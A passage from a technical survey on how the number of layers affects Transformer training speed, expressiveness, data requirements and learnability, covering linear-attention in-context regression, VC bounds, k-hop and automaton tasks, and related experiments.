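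Arora and colleagues tested how depth affects training speed on a regression task with 2,565 gas-sensor readings. With one learning rate for every depth, deeper networks seemed to train faster. After they tuned the rate separately for each depth, networks with two or three layers trained slightly slower than a single layer with ℓ2 loss and much faster with ℓ4 loss.

Better optimisers already provide some of the benefit of depth. For p = 4, a three-layer network trained with plain gradient descent beat a single layer trained with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, which adapt step sizes during training. But a single layer trained with Adam, the kind of optimiser usually used for Transformers, was considerably faster than the deep network with plain gradient descent. Training the deeper networks with Adam was faster still.

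Too many layers can stop training. If every layer starts with a norm of r = 0.1, the factor r^(2N−2) is 0.01 for two layers and 10⁻¹⁴ for eight. In the experiments, a four-layer network that started near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer one was still stuck after 100,000. Starting each layer close to the identity matrix solved the problem. Such a layer initially passes its input on almost unchanged, and the residual stream does something similar for a Transformer.

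### What carries over to attention

This result does not transfer directly to Transformers, because adding a Transformer layer increases capacity. Language models also train with Adam and do not use an l₄ loss. There is some evidence of a similar speedup outside linear networks. Arora and colleagues took a small image classifier with ReLUs and replaced each matrix in its dense layers with a product of two. This added about 15% to the parameter count but no capacity, and training sped up considerably.

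Attention already contains a product of this kind, since the score q·k depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) merged the two matrices into one in *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)* and found largely the same loss curves as with separate matrices. So this redundancy seems to matter little, at least in their simplified Transformer, which has no softmax or feed-forward blocks.

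They trained that model on regression problems written into the prompt. Each prompt gave 20 inputs of five numbers each, with outputs generated by one random linear rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. They compared 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers and chose learning rates separately for each depth.

Ahn and colleagues found that the gap between Adam and stochastic gradient descent widened as they added layers. The shape of the loss probably explains this. They measured the ratio of its largest curvature to its median curvature along each optimiser's path. When this ratio is high, a step that is safe in the most curved direction is too short in most others. The ratio was higher for stochastic gradient descent than for Adam, and the difference was larger with four or more layers than with two.

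Yet deeper models reached a lower loss with both optimisers, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to their larger capacity. In this task, depth apparently made the loss harder to minimise by plain gradient descent but also made better solutions available. Comparing only final losses would have missed the added difficulty. The task is simple enough that one can calculate what each extra layer contributes, as the next section does.

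### Trading layers for heads

*Leaner Transformers* (Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey, 2025) proposes that extra attention heads can replace some layers because adding either makes optimisation easier. The argument uses the condition number of a matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value (roughly, how much more the matrix stretches some directions than others). Gradient descent tends to converge faster when this ratio is close to 1.

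Placing the outputs of all the heads in a layer side by side gives a matrix with one row for each of n tokens and m columns, where m is the number of heads times the size of each head's output. If the entries were independent Gaussians and m were larger than n, the matrix's condition number would be about (√m + √n)/(√m − √n). For 200 tokens and heads of size 64, this is 3.1 with 12 heads and 2.4 with 18, and it approaches 1 as the number of heads grows.

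Their experiments with ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 layers and 12 heads, agree with the predicted direction. The measured condition number fell as they added heads. Versions with 8 layers and more than 12 heads were more accurate than the original, with 61 to 67 million parameters instead of 86.6 million. In a BERT-type language model, 10 layers with 24 heads did about as well as 16 layers with 12 heads on a set of language-understanding tests.

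These results show that the original models had more layers than they needed for their accuracy. They are weaker evidence that conditioning is the reason, because Saratchandran and colleagues trained the image models to convergence and compared final accuracy, not speed. The added heads also increase capacity, since each can gather different information. The researchers acknowledge that they have no complete theoretical explanation for why added heads can make up for removed layers.

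For long inputs, where n is larger than m, the two swap places in the Gaussian formula, and adding heads makes the condition number worse. For 8,192 tokens, it rises from 1.9 with 12 heads to 2.2 with 18. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the same benefit in a small language model with a long context. Heads in the same layer also cannot chain look-ups, which limits how many layers they can replace in tasks that depend on such chains.

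### Depth and the number of training examples

Learning theory usually measures how much data a class of models needs by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. A class with a higher VC dimension can fit more accidental patterns, so in the worst case it needs proportionally more examples before a good fit to the training data guarantees good predictions on new data.

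*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a Transformer with L layers, W parameters and inputs of T tokens has a VC dimension of at most order L·W·log(TW). It also constructs Transformers that nearly reach this limit, with a VC dimension of at least order L·W·log(TW/L). The model uses hard attention, in which each head attends only to the tokens with the highest score.

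The factor L comes from counting the possible combinations of which tokens the heads select and which ReLUs output zero. For any one combination, the network's output is a polynomial in its weights, and polynomials of limited degree can produce only a limited number of label patterns. Each layer multiplies the number of combinations, so the logarithm of that number, which controls the VC dimension, grows in proportion to depth. Depth plays a similar role in the lower-bound construction, where every layer adds another round of attention look-ups, and each look-up can set about log₂ T labels by picking one of T positions.

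Doubling the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant doubles the worst-case data requirement. If the width stays the same instead, the number of parameters also doubles, and the requirement roughly quadruples. So if a shallow model and a deep one fit the training data equally well, the shallow one has the better worst-case guarantee.

This changes if the shallow model has to be much larger to fit the task at all. On the induction task, for example, a one-layer model has to grow with the length of the input, while a two-layer model does not. On long inputs, the two-layer model then has the smaller L·W, so the bound favours depth.

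Yang, Srebro and Li extend the analysis to models that write out intermediate steps before answering. If the training data include all T′ steps, the amount of data needed is on the order of L·W·log((T + T′)W). This grows only logarithmically with the number of written steps, but in proportion to the number of layers. By this measure, adding computation as written steps requires much less data than adding it as layers, provided that someone can supply the steps.

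### Typical solutions instead of worst cases

The worst-case numbers are far larger than training needs in practice. For 12 layers, 10 million parameters and 1,024 tokens, L·W·log₂(TW) is about 4 billion. Yet Kövér and colleagues trained Transformers with widths of up to 1,024 on only 10,000 strings of 100 bits, and all learned to tell perfectly whether a string contained more 1s than 0s.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) analyses a typical solution that fits the training data, whereas a worst-case bound must hold for every such solution, including those that give absurd answers on all other inputs. The paper considers a learner that repeatedly draws random weights until a network fits every training example. This stands in for gradient descent's tendency to find solutions that take up a large part of the space of possible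 weights. Simple functions take up more of that space because a large network can implement them in many ways.

The number of examples needed then depends on the size of both the trained network and the smallest network that computes the target. Suppose the target needs L_t layers of width D_t, the trained network has L_s layers of width D_s, and the inputs use an alphabet of A symbols. The number of examples scales with L_s·D_s² + A·D_s in the worst case, and with L_t·D_t² + D_s·D_t·(L_s + L_t) + A·D_s for the typical solution. The table gives both quantities, without constant factors, for a network of width 768, ten symbols, and a target that needs two layers of width 64.

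| Layers in the trained network | Worst case | Typical solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 million | 0.41 million |
| 12 | 7.1 million | 0.70 million |
| 24 | 14.2 million | 1.29 million |

Each extra layer adds one-twelfth as much to the typical data requirement as to the worst-case one, because the trained network is 12 times as wide as the target. The typical requirement still grows with depth, so the result weakens the case against extra layers but gives no statistical reason to add them. It assumes weights with a fixed number of bits and no position encodings, and a random draw is only a rough model of gradient descent.

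### Longer examples for deeper models

Depth also affects how long the training examples must be for the model to work on longer inputs. Henry and colleagues prove that if two of their Transformers agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. Their bound on C increases with the number of layers, and they show that any such bound must grow at least in proportion to depth. The likely intuition, based on the block languages in the previous section, is that a deeper network can track more alternating blocks, so it can match the target on every short string and still go wrong when a later block begins. Only strings long enough to contain that block reveal the error.

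Strings slightly longer than C are not enough in practice, because few of them contain the informative sequence. In the bound, the share of useful strings of length K is the probability of at least C successes in K random trials, each with a success rate of 1/A. With two symbols and C = 20, this is about one in a million for K = 20 and 56% for K = 40, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 590,000. Lengthening the strings further helps less than adding examples. A deeper model trained on short strings may therefore need longer strings more than additional ones.

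### Functions that training does not find

If training resembles a random draw of weights, it should struggle with functions that take up almost none of the weight space. Kövér and colleagues make this kind of argument about parity. They look at the sensitivity of each string separately instead of averaging over all strings. They prove that, for large enough n, almost every random Transformer with L layers of width D gives at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length n a sensitivity of zero. Random weights therefore almost never compute a function with fewer zero-sensitivity strings, including parity, which has none.

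Parity has no inputs whose answer stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. Majority, which asks whether there are more 1s than 0s, has exponentially many, because a single flip matters only when the counts are nearly equal. The theorem therefore does not rule out majority. It does rule out a function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer.

In the experiments, with 2 to 6 layers and 100-bit strings, all the models learned majority and the first-bit function perfectly but failed to learn parity. Their success on the first-bit function shows that the theorem's "large enough" can mean much longer than 100 bits. The theorem also cannot by itself explain the failure on parity, since it applies equally to parity and the first-bit function. The two do differ in average sensitivity, which is 1 for the first bit and 100 for parity on these strings.

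The theorem's guarantee gets weaker as L grows, but this may only reflect the method of proof, not a benefit of depth. For a width of 768, the exponent is about 187 with 2 layers, 27 with 12, and below zero from 77 layers on. Layer normalisation can amplify small differences between inputs, and the proof has to allow for this in every layer. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, random networks of all the depths they tried were strongly biased towards sensitivities near zero. They suspect that the true number of zero-sensitivity strings is exponential in n. They chose the number of layers at random along with other settings, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of depth, but they give no sign that going beyond two layers makes parity learnable.

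Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) make a conflicting claim about majority in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*. They consider majority over a hidden subset containing a constant fraction of the bits. They state that after a realistic amount of gradient-based training, a model's expected squared error is close to 1, no better than always answering 0.

This cannot be right in general. If the subset contains half of the bits, the majority over all the bits has a correlation of about 0.5 with the majority over the subset, whichever bits it contains. With answers coded as +1 and −1, a model that outputs 0.5 times the majority over all the bits therefore has a squared error of about 0.75 without learning which bits are in the subset. Finding the exact subset may still be hard, but majority is not a good example of a function that Transformers can represent but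 fail to learn.

The strongest evidence that depth does not always help comes from the cycle task, which Abbe, Bengio and colleagues introduced in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). The input lists the edges of a graph that is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes, and the model has to say whether two given nodes are connected. A Transformer whose depth grows like log n can compute the answer, since this is a case of graph connectivity.

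Learning it is harder. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both kinds of graph, so a model has no information about the answer until it combines at least n edges. Training usually builds a solution from partial patterns that already improve the predictions, but this task has none. For models similar to GPT-2 with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, the number of training steps needed grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed for n ≥ 7, even after 100,000 steps.

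For a variant with either one cycle of 3n nodes or three cycles of n, Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random initial weights does not do noticeably better than guessing. The theorem covers Transformers of any polynomial size, including those with far more than the log n layers that suffice to compute the answer. It relies on technical assumptions, such as bidirectional attention and random position encodings, and Abbe and colleagues expect that other choices could make some such functions easier to learn.

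Changing the training data does help. When Abbe and colleagues trained models to write out suitable intermediate steps, each step depended on only a few tokens, and the models could learn the task. In their theory, extra space for writing did not help unless the training data showed the model what to write there. This matches the multiplication experiments, where intermediate steps in the training data helped and extra layers did not.

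## In-context regression, where both effects can be calculated

For the regression task that Ahn and colleagues used, we can calculate both the lowest loss possible at each depth and how quickly training reaches it. Each prompt contains P examples, and each example is a vector x of D numbers with a label y = w·x. The prompt ends with a query, a new x whose label the model must predict. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt. The loss is the mean squared error of the prediction, scaled so that a model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.

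Most of the theory is about linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the weight that token i gives to token j is q_i · k_j and can be negative. Unless stated otherwise, the models below also have no feed-forward blocks.

### One gradient step per layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single linear-attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This step happens during one forward pass and is separate from the training that sets the model's weights.

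Let ŵ be the current guess at the rule, starting at zero, and let e_j = y_j − ŵ·x_j be the error it leaves on example j. A gradient step of size c on half the mean squared error changes ŵ to

ŵ + (c/P) Σ_j e_j x_j.

The prediction for any input x therefore changes by (c/P) Σ_j e_j (x_j · x). A linear-attention head computes this kind of sum if it uses x as the query, x_j as the key and e_j as the value.

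Each token's vector holds its x and one running number, but not ŵ itself. In an example's token, this number is the error e_j, which starts as the label. In the query's token, it is the negative of the prediction, which starts at zero. The head subtracts the sum above from each token's number, and the next layer repeats the process with the updated errors.

Suppose the examples are x = (1, 0) with label 3 and x = (0, 1) with label 1. The rule is then (3, 1), and the correct answer for the query (1, 1) is 4. With c = 1, the first layer predicts ½(3 + 1) = 2 and leaves errors of 1.5 and 0.5 on the two examples. The second layer adds ½(1.5 + 0.5) = 1, which brings the prediction to 3. With c = 2, a single layer predicts 4.

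Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear-attention layers on prompts of ten examples. The trained layers performed just like one gradient step, and their weights matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't change the output. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention can't do better than one gradient step.

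How much each step helps depends on the covariance matrix of the examples, (1/P) Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ. Each of its eigenvalues λ measures how much the examples vary along one direction. A step of size c multiplies the error in ŵ along that direction by 1 − cλ, so L equal steps multiply it by (1 − cλ)^L. In the example above, both eigenvalues are ½, so one step with c = 2 removes the whole error. If the first example were x = (2, 0) with label 6, the eigenvalues would be 2 and ½, and no single step could remove both errors.

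### A floor that training cannot lower

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) uses this rule to calculate the loss of linear-attention models of any depth. In most of the analysis, all L layers share the same weights, so the model is a looped Transformer with one step size. The analysis covers three ways of generating the prompts.

In the simplest, every entry of x is an independent standard Gaussian number. With unlimited examples, all the eigenvalues equal 1, and one layer with c = 1 solves the task. With fewer examples, the eigenvalues spread out and no single step suits them all. Let α = P/D be the number of examples per dimension. At α = 1, the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4, and the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and λ⁴ are 1, 2, 5 and 14. The loss is the average of (1 − cλ)^(2L), which gives

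- 1 − 2c + 2c² for one layer, and
- 1 − 4c + 12c² − 20c³ + 14c⁴ for two layers.

Both losses are lowest at c = ½, where they equal 1/2 for one layer and 3/8 for two. The same calculation gives 5/16 for three layers. These losses remain after unlimited training, so training a one-layer model for longer does not make it match a deeper one.

The prompt contains enough information to do better, because with no noise in the labels, D examples give D equations for the D unknown numbers in w and so determine the rule exactly. The shallow models do too little computation to extract it. At α = 1, the formula's floor for L layers equals the probability that 2L fair coin tosses give exactly L heads. It falls slowly, roughly as 1/√(πL). It is 0.16 for 12 layers and drops below 0.1 only at 32. In training runs with D = 32, Bordelon and colleagues found final losses close to those their formula predicts.

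Longer prompts shrink the gap. For one layer, the formula gives a floor of 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.09 at α = 10. The paper also prints (1 + α)⁻² for this case, which conflicts with its own formula but matches an appendix expression that omits the variation in the examples' covariance from prompt to prompt.

### How depth slows training on long prompts

When the prompt is very long, every depth can reach zero loss, so depth can only affect speed. All the eigenvalues are then 1. Let γ = cL, the total of the step sizes across the layers, and let u = 1 − γ/L be the share of the error that remains after each layer. The loss is u^(2L). Bordelon and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with a very small learning rate, starting from γ = 0. Their equation for it becomes

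dγ/dt = u^(2L−1),

where t is the number of training steps times the learning rate. For one layer, this gives u = e^(−t). For two layers, it gives du/dt = −½u³, so u² = 1/(1 + t). The table shows the resulting losses next to the floors for α = 1.

| Layers | Floor at α = 1 | Loss on very long prompts | t needed for a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | e^(−2t) | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/(1 + t)² | 9 |
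| 3 | 5/16 | (1 + 4t/3)^(−3/2) | 15.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1/(1 + 2t) | 49.5 |

Adding layers therefore slows training in this case. In a deeper model, the loss is a higher power of the remaining error, so it is flatter near its minimum and the gradient shrinks sooner. The l_p losses in the previous section were flat in the same way, but there extra linear layers partly corrected the flatness instead of causing it.

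The times in the table depend on how the learning rate scales with depth. They assume that the layers share weights and that the model divides each layer's contribution by L. If every layer has its own weights, each receives only 1/L of the gradient, so the learning rate must be L times as large to give the same curves. With an unchanged rate, two layers would need t = 18 to reach a loss of 0.01. If the model instead shares weights but does not divide by L, two layers train four times as fast as in the table and reach 0.01 at t = 2.25, slightly before the one-layer model. But the shape of the curve does not change, so the one-layer model still reaches low losses sooner. It reaches 0.0001 at t = 4.6, and the two-layer model at t = 24.75.

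With short prompts, both effects appear in the same training run. At α = 1, with shared weights and the division by L, the two-layer model has a higher loss than the one-layer model until about t = 1. By then the one-layer model's loss is within 2% of its minimum of 1/2, while the two-layer model's loss keeps falling towards 3/8.

### Covariances that differ between prompts

In the second setting, the inputs vary more along some directions than others, but their covariance is the same in every prompt. Training can then store the inverse covariance in the attention weights, and the model uses it to rescale each direction so that every eigenvalue becomes 1 (preconditioning). With long prompts, one layer is again enough to reach zero loss, and depth helps only when the prompt is short.

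This solution is fragile because it relies on the covariance seen in training. Suppose that in a new prompt, the inputs vary r times as much along one direction as they did in training. Each layer then multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − r. Extra layers help the model recover if r = 1.5, because each one halves the size of the error, but they increase the error if r = 3, because each one doubles it.

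In the third setting, Bordelon and colleagues rotate the covariance at random for each prompt, so the high-variance directions change every time and stored weights cannot correct for them. They prove that training by gradient flow leads the model to perform plain gradient descent, with one step size c for all directions. The step has to be small enough not to overshoot along the direction with the most variance, so c is about 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Along a direction with a tenth as much variance, each layer removes 10% of the error, leaving 81% of the squared error after one layer, 28% after six and 8% after 12. Longer prompts do not change this, so here depth lowers the loss at any prompt length.

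To turn this into a scaling law, they assume that the k-th largest eigenvalue shrinks like k^(−ν), and that the directions beyond the k-th account for a share of the labels' variance that shrinks like k^(−νβ). The constants ν and β describe how quickly the data's less important directions fade. The loss is then approximately

c_t t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_N N^(−νβ) + c_L L^(−β) + c_P P^(−νβ),

with separate terms for training time t, width N, depth L and prompt length P. After L layers, the model has learned the directions whose eigenvalues are at least about λ₁/L. There are roughly L^(1/ν) of them, and the rest contribute a loss of about L^(−β). Width and prompt length have simpler effects, since a model of width N can pass on only N directions and P examples reveal only P.

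Because the terms add up, more of one resource cannot make up for a shortage of another. If β = 1, doubling the number of layers halves the depth term, but training longer does not change it. The time term does not contain L, so extra layers do not speed up training in this setting. For a given amount of compute, the best shape balances the width and depth terms, which means L grows like N^ν. If ν = 2, for example, doubling the width requires four times as many layers.

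Bordelon and colleagues also trained the query, key and value matrices separately instead of merging them into one. This sped up training: for β = 1, the time term falls like t^(−5/7) instead of t^(−1/3). The depth term did not change, and only adding layers lowered the depth floor. In experiments with softmax attention and the Adam optimiser, deeper models still reached lower losses. The formula is for linear attention, and its "width" is only the rank of a fixed projection of the inputs.

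### Different steps in different layers

Sharing weights across layers reduces capacity somewhat. At α = 1, two layers with step sizes of 1 and 1/3 have a loss of 1/3, compared with 3/8 for two equal steps. Gradient flow does not find the unequal steps if the layers start out identical, because identical layers receive the same gradient and so stay identical. But equal steps are not a local minimum. Raising one step and lowering the other by the same small amount reduces the loss, so any small difference between the layers tends to grow.

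Trained models seem to benefit from separate weights in each layer. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, trained linear-attention models with separate queries and keys in each layer on prompts with rotated covariances. In one setting, the theory for equal steps predicts that the loss falls like 1/L, and the best possible choice of steps would give 1/L². The measured exponent was 1.49. In all seven settings they report, the measured exponent lay between the two predictions.

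Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, prove that if the layers leave the x's unchanged, as in gradient descent, a model needs at least on the order of √κ layers to work for all covariances with eigenvalues between 1 and κ. Here κ is the largest possible condition number.

The proof multiplies all the x's and y's in the prompt by the same factor, which leaves the rule and the correct answer unchanged. But the output of an L-layer linear-attention model is a polynomial in the square of that factor, with degree at most L, and it equals zero when the factor is zero. Such a polynomial can stay close to a non-zero constant only over a range that grows like L², so covering a range of κ takes about √κ layers.

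A model with well-chosen, different steps in each layer matches this bound, which is on the order of √κ layers. Repeating the same step takes on the order of κ layers. If the layers can also transform the x's, the degree can grow much faster with depth, and the bound falls to the order of log κ. An existing construction based on Newton's method achieves that while repeating the same layers. For κ = 100, this means about 10 layers with different steps, 100 with a repeated step, and 5 when the layers also transform the x's, ignoring constant factors and the accuracy required. In experiments with ten-dimensional inputs, widening the range of eigenvalues from 1–2 to 1–8 increased the number of layers needed for a low loss.

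Separate weights can also make a model less robust. Suppose that every training prompt has eigenvalues of either 1 or 10. Three layers with steps of 1, 1 and 1/10 then solve every prompt exactly, because one of the layers always removes the whole error. But on a prompt with an eigenvalue of 8, the three layers multiply the error by −7, −7 and 0.2, which makes it almost ten times as large. Each further layer with a step of 1 would make it seven times larger. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a more general result: a model can have the lowest possible training loss while its loss on slightly different prompts grows exponentially with depth.

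A looped model cannot use this trick because it has only one step size, which must shrink the error for all the eigenvalues it meets in training. They prove that if the training prompts include enough large eigenvalues in every direction, the best looped model also works on nearly any other mixture of eigenvalues within the range. The theorem about separate weights shows only that a fragile solution exists, and training might find a better one. In their experiments, though, looped models were consistently more robust to small shifts in the covariance than models with separate weights, and about as accurate without a shift.

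### Look-ups that depend on earlier results

In all of these settings, the rule w has a Gaussian distribution. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, show that this assumption matters. They compare one layer that passes dL numbers with L layers that pass d numbers each, so both models can pass the same total amount of information through attention. They use independent inputs and very long prompts, so that the gradient-descent argument gives no reason to add layers.

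Each number can be seen as a measurement of the rule along some direction. When the rule is Gaussian, the uncertainty left after a measurement does not depend on the result. All the measurements can therefore be set in advance, and one wide layer does as well as many narrow ones.

Raj and Reddy then draw the rule from a tree. Each branching point corresponds to one coordinate of w, and each rule combines only the coordinates along one path from the root to a leaf. In a tree with ten levels, a rule therefore uses just ten of the 1,023 coordinates. The model's measurement at one branching point determines which branch to examine next. Ten layers that pass one number each can follow the path, but one layer that passes ten numbers has to choose all ten without knowing the path.

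In this design, the feed-forward blocks use the results so far to determine what the next attention layer collects. Raj and Reddy trained linear-attention Transformers whose losses matched the theory. They also intervened on the models' intermediate results and found that these control what later layers look up. The advantage of depth holds only when communication is limited, since a single layer that passed all 1,023 numbers would make this selection unnecessary. As in the induction task, one layer can make up for missing depth only by being much wider.

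Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) also departed from the Gaussian setting in *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*. They gave linear-attention models ten sequences from the same Markov chain and had them complete another one. For three-state chains, average accuracy over five training runs rose from 0.55 with one layer to 0.98 with three.

The experiment does not show whether the one-layer model lacked capacity or failed to learn. Ding and colleagues prove that working out one-layer weights from the ideal solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for long sequences. This does not prove that no suitable weights exist, although they do give an example of a longer chain where none do. The accuracy of 0.98 is also surprising. If a three-state chain's transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, even a model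 that knows them exactly predicts the next state correctly only about 61% of the time. The higher score suggests that the chains were close to deterministic, which would make the task more like a look-up than like estimating probabilities.

### What softmax changes

Peng and colleagues compared linear and softmax attention on two tasks with rotated covariances. The easier one is the regression task with prompts so long that some example nearly matches the query. A model can then solve it by finding that example and copying its label. With linear attention, the loss fell gradually as they added layers, at a rate that depended on the eigenvalues. The model learned high-variance directions in the first few layers and the others only at greater depth. With softmax attention, one layer reached zero loss for every covariance they tried. Training made the queries and keys so large that nearly all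 the attention went to the matching example.

Linear attention therefore needs much of its depth on this task because it leaves out the softmax. But copying works only if the prompt contains a close match to the query, and the number of examples needed to find one grows exponentially with D. At α = 1, a prompt in 32 dimensions has only 32 examples, and none is likely to be close. So this result does not remove the floors calculated above for short prompts, though they have been derived only for linear attention.

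In the harder task, the correct answer is the average of the labels of the two examples most similar to the query. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers because it cannot pick out individual examples, so it captures only the part of the answer that the covariance predicts. With softmax attention, the loss kept falling towards a much lower floor, and the excess above that floor shrank like 1/L with depth L. In one setting, the floors were 1.3 for softmax attention and 23 for linear attention.

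They explain the 1/L term by averaging. In their main model, the layers do not update the examples, so each layer makes its own estimate from the same prompt, and the output is the mean of the L estimates. If the layers' errors have a shared part and a part specific to each layer, averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the square of the layer-specific part by L. The shared part sets the floor on the error, and it arises because a softmax can hardly give exactly half its weight to each of two examples and none to the rest, whatever the prompt.

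A single layer with L heads could compute the same average, so this gain does not require layers to run in sequence. On this task, depth acts as extra width. Peng and colleagues found a similar trend when they let layers build on each other's results, and a 1/L curve also fits the losses of some language models. Because averaging alone can produce such a curve, it is weak evidence that a model needs its layers in sequence.

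## Training experiments on synthetic tasks

For tasks other than in-context regression, researchers can rarely calculate the lowest possible loss at each depth, so they train models of several depths and see which succeed. Usually, models below a certain depth fail and deeper ones succeed. To find out whether the shallow models cannot represent a solution or training fails to find one, researchers can train wider models, repeat runs with different random starting weights, or change the training data while keeping the architecture fixed.

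### Twice as many hops with each layer

The k-hop task, in which a model follows a chain of k look-ups through the prompt, produces the sharpest thresholds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* trained GPT-2-style models with 2 to 6 layers, four heads and a width of 128 (0.4 to 1.2 million parameters). Each prompt was a number k between 0 and 16 followed by 99 symbols from an alphabet of four, so a single model had to handle chains of every length. Every run used the same learning rate and lasted 100,000 steps, with 32 new prompts per step.

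Two layers were enough for one hop, but two-layer models got at least 10% of the answers wrong on every longer chain. Three layers were enough for two hops, four layers for four, five for eight and six for 16. These depths equal ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, the minimum at which pointer doubling over k hops is possible.

The attention patterns also resemble pointer doubling. On a 16-hop prompt, one head in the first layer of a six-layer model attended to the previous token, and one in the second layer found the first hop. Heads in layers 3 to 6 attended to the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops along the chain, where the construction would use 1, 2, 4 and 8. A four-layer model, which got 61% of its 16-hop answers wrong, also found the first hop in its second layer, but the heads in its later layers showed no clear link to any point further along the chain.

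The shallow models therefore seem to have had too few layers for this method, but theory does not rule out other methods. The lower bound of about log k layers applies only if width × heads grows more slowly than k, and here the width alone is larger than the whole input. The relevant part of the input is even shorter. With four symbols and no immediate repeats, a symbol reappears after four positions on average, so each hop moves back about three positions and 16 hops move back about 48. A vector of 128 numbers can hold all the symbols in those positions, and a large enough feed-forward block could compute the answer from them without a chain of look-ups.

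Doubling the width and the number of heads helped roughly as much as adding a layer, but took many more parameters. A four-layer model of width 256 performed about as well as a five-layer model of width 128, with 3.2 million parameters instead of 1.0 million. Size alone does not explain why the deeper models did better. A two-layer model of width 256 had 1.6 million parameters, more than the six-layer model of width 128, but handled only about two hops, compared with 16 for the six-layer model. Every run stopped at 100,000 steps, so it is unclear whether the shallow models would have improved with much longer training.

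### The best run and the typical run

Liu and colleagues ran a broader test, with 19 automata and every depth from 1 to 16. Their models read 100 random input symbols and had to output the automaton's state after each one. Each model had a width of 512 and eight heads and trained on 600,000 to 5 million new sequences. Liu and colleagues repeated each setting 20 times and reported the best and median accuracy. If one run succeeds, suitable weights exist, at least for random sequences like those in the test. The median shows how reliably training finds them.

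The table gives the smallest depth at which accuracy reached 99%. In the permutation tasks, each symbol rearranges some objects, and the state is their current order. The quaternion group is another set of eight elements with its own multiplication rule.

| Task | States | Layers, best run | Layers, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on a line of nine squares | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 16 |
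| Rotations and reflections of a square | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Quaternion group | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 7 | 8 |
| All permutations of four objects | 24 | 13 | none up to 16 |
| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 13 | 16 |

For the walker, the best one-layer run reached 92.2% and the median run 91.4%, while with two layers both reached 100%. Bad luck in training would likely have spread the one-layer scores more widely, so the one-layer models probably could not represent a better solution at this width.

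On parity, by contrast, extra depth seems to help by making a successful run more likely. The best two-layer run reached 99.8%, so two layers are enough to represent the solution, but the median two-layer run reached only 83.0%. The median did not pass 99% until the models had 16 layers, and it did not rise steadily, falling from 98.3% with 11 layers to 86.4% with 12.

Extra layers can also make training less reliable. On a task that combines three independent parities, the best run reached 99.9% accuracy with three layers but only 80.6% with 16, and the median fell from 60.6% to 48.4%. A 16-layer model can represent anything that a three-layer model of the same width can, because its other 13 layers can leave the residual stream unchanged, so its lower accuracy must come from training. Liu and colleagues describe runs that stalled, went backwards or lost accuracy after reaching a good solution.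 Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

The permutation tasks show how a depth threshold can be mistaken for a limit on capacity. The task with even permutations of five objects used three input symbols, each of which cycles three of the objects. The four-object task used two of the same symbols, so it is a special case in which the fifth object never moves. Seven layers were enough to reach 100% with five objects, but the best seven-layer run with four objects reached only 90.9%. It is therefore very likely that a seven-layer model can represent the four-object task and that training failed to find the solution.

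This inference is uncertain because random five-object sequences almost never leave out the third symbol, so a model could do well on them with a method that fails when that symbol is missing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels explain the difference. Five objects have 60 possible arrangements in this task and four objects have 12, so each label in the larger task gives the model more information about what to compute.

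The depths in the table only partly match the theory of shortcuts. The rotations and reflections of a square break down into smaller groups more simply than the quaternion group does, and they needed half as many layers. But the theory also implies that as inputs get longer, the number of layers needed eventually stops growing for permutations of four objects and keeps growing for permutations of five. Both needed 13 layers at length 100. Either sequences of this length are too short to show the difference, or training difficulties hide it.

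### Why parity was learnable here

Liu and colleagues' models learned parity, whereas models with 2 to 6 layers never learned the parity of 100-bit strings in the experiments by Kövér and colleagues. The main reason is probably the difference in labels. Liu and colleagues gave their models the correct state after every symbol, so the labels for each sequence included the parity of its first two bits, its first three bits and so on. These short cases are easy to learn, and training can build on them.

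A model can score high on random sequences without having learned parity in general. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer Transformers on 40-bit sequences in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy dropped on sequences of the same length with unusually few or many 1s, and dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both cases.

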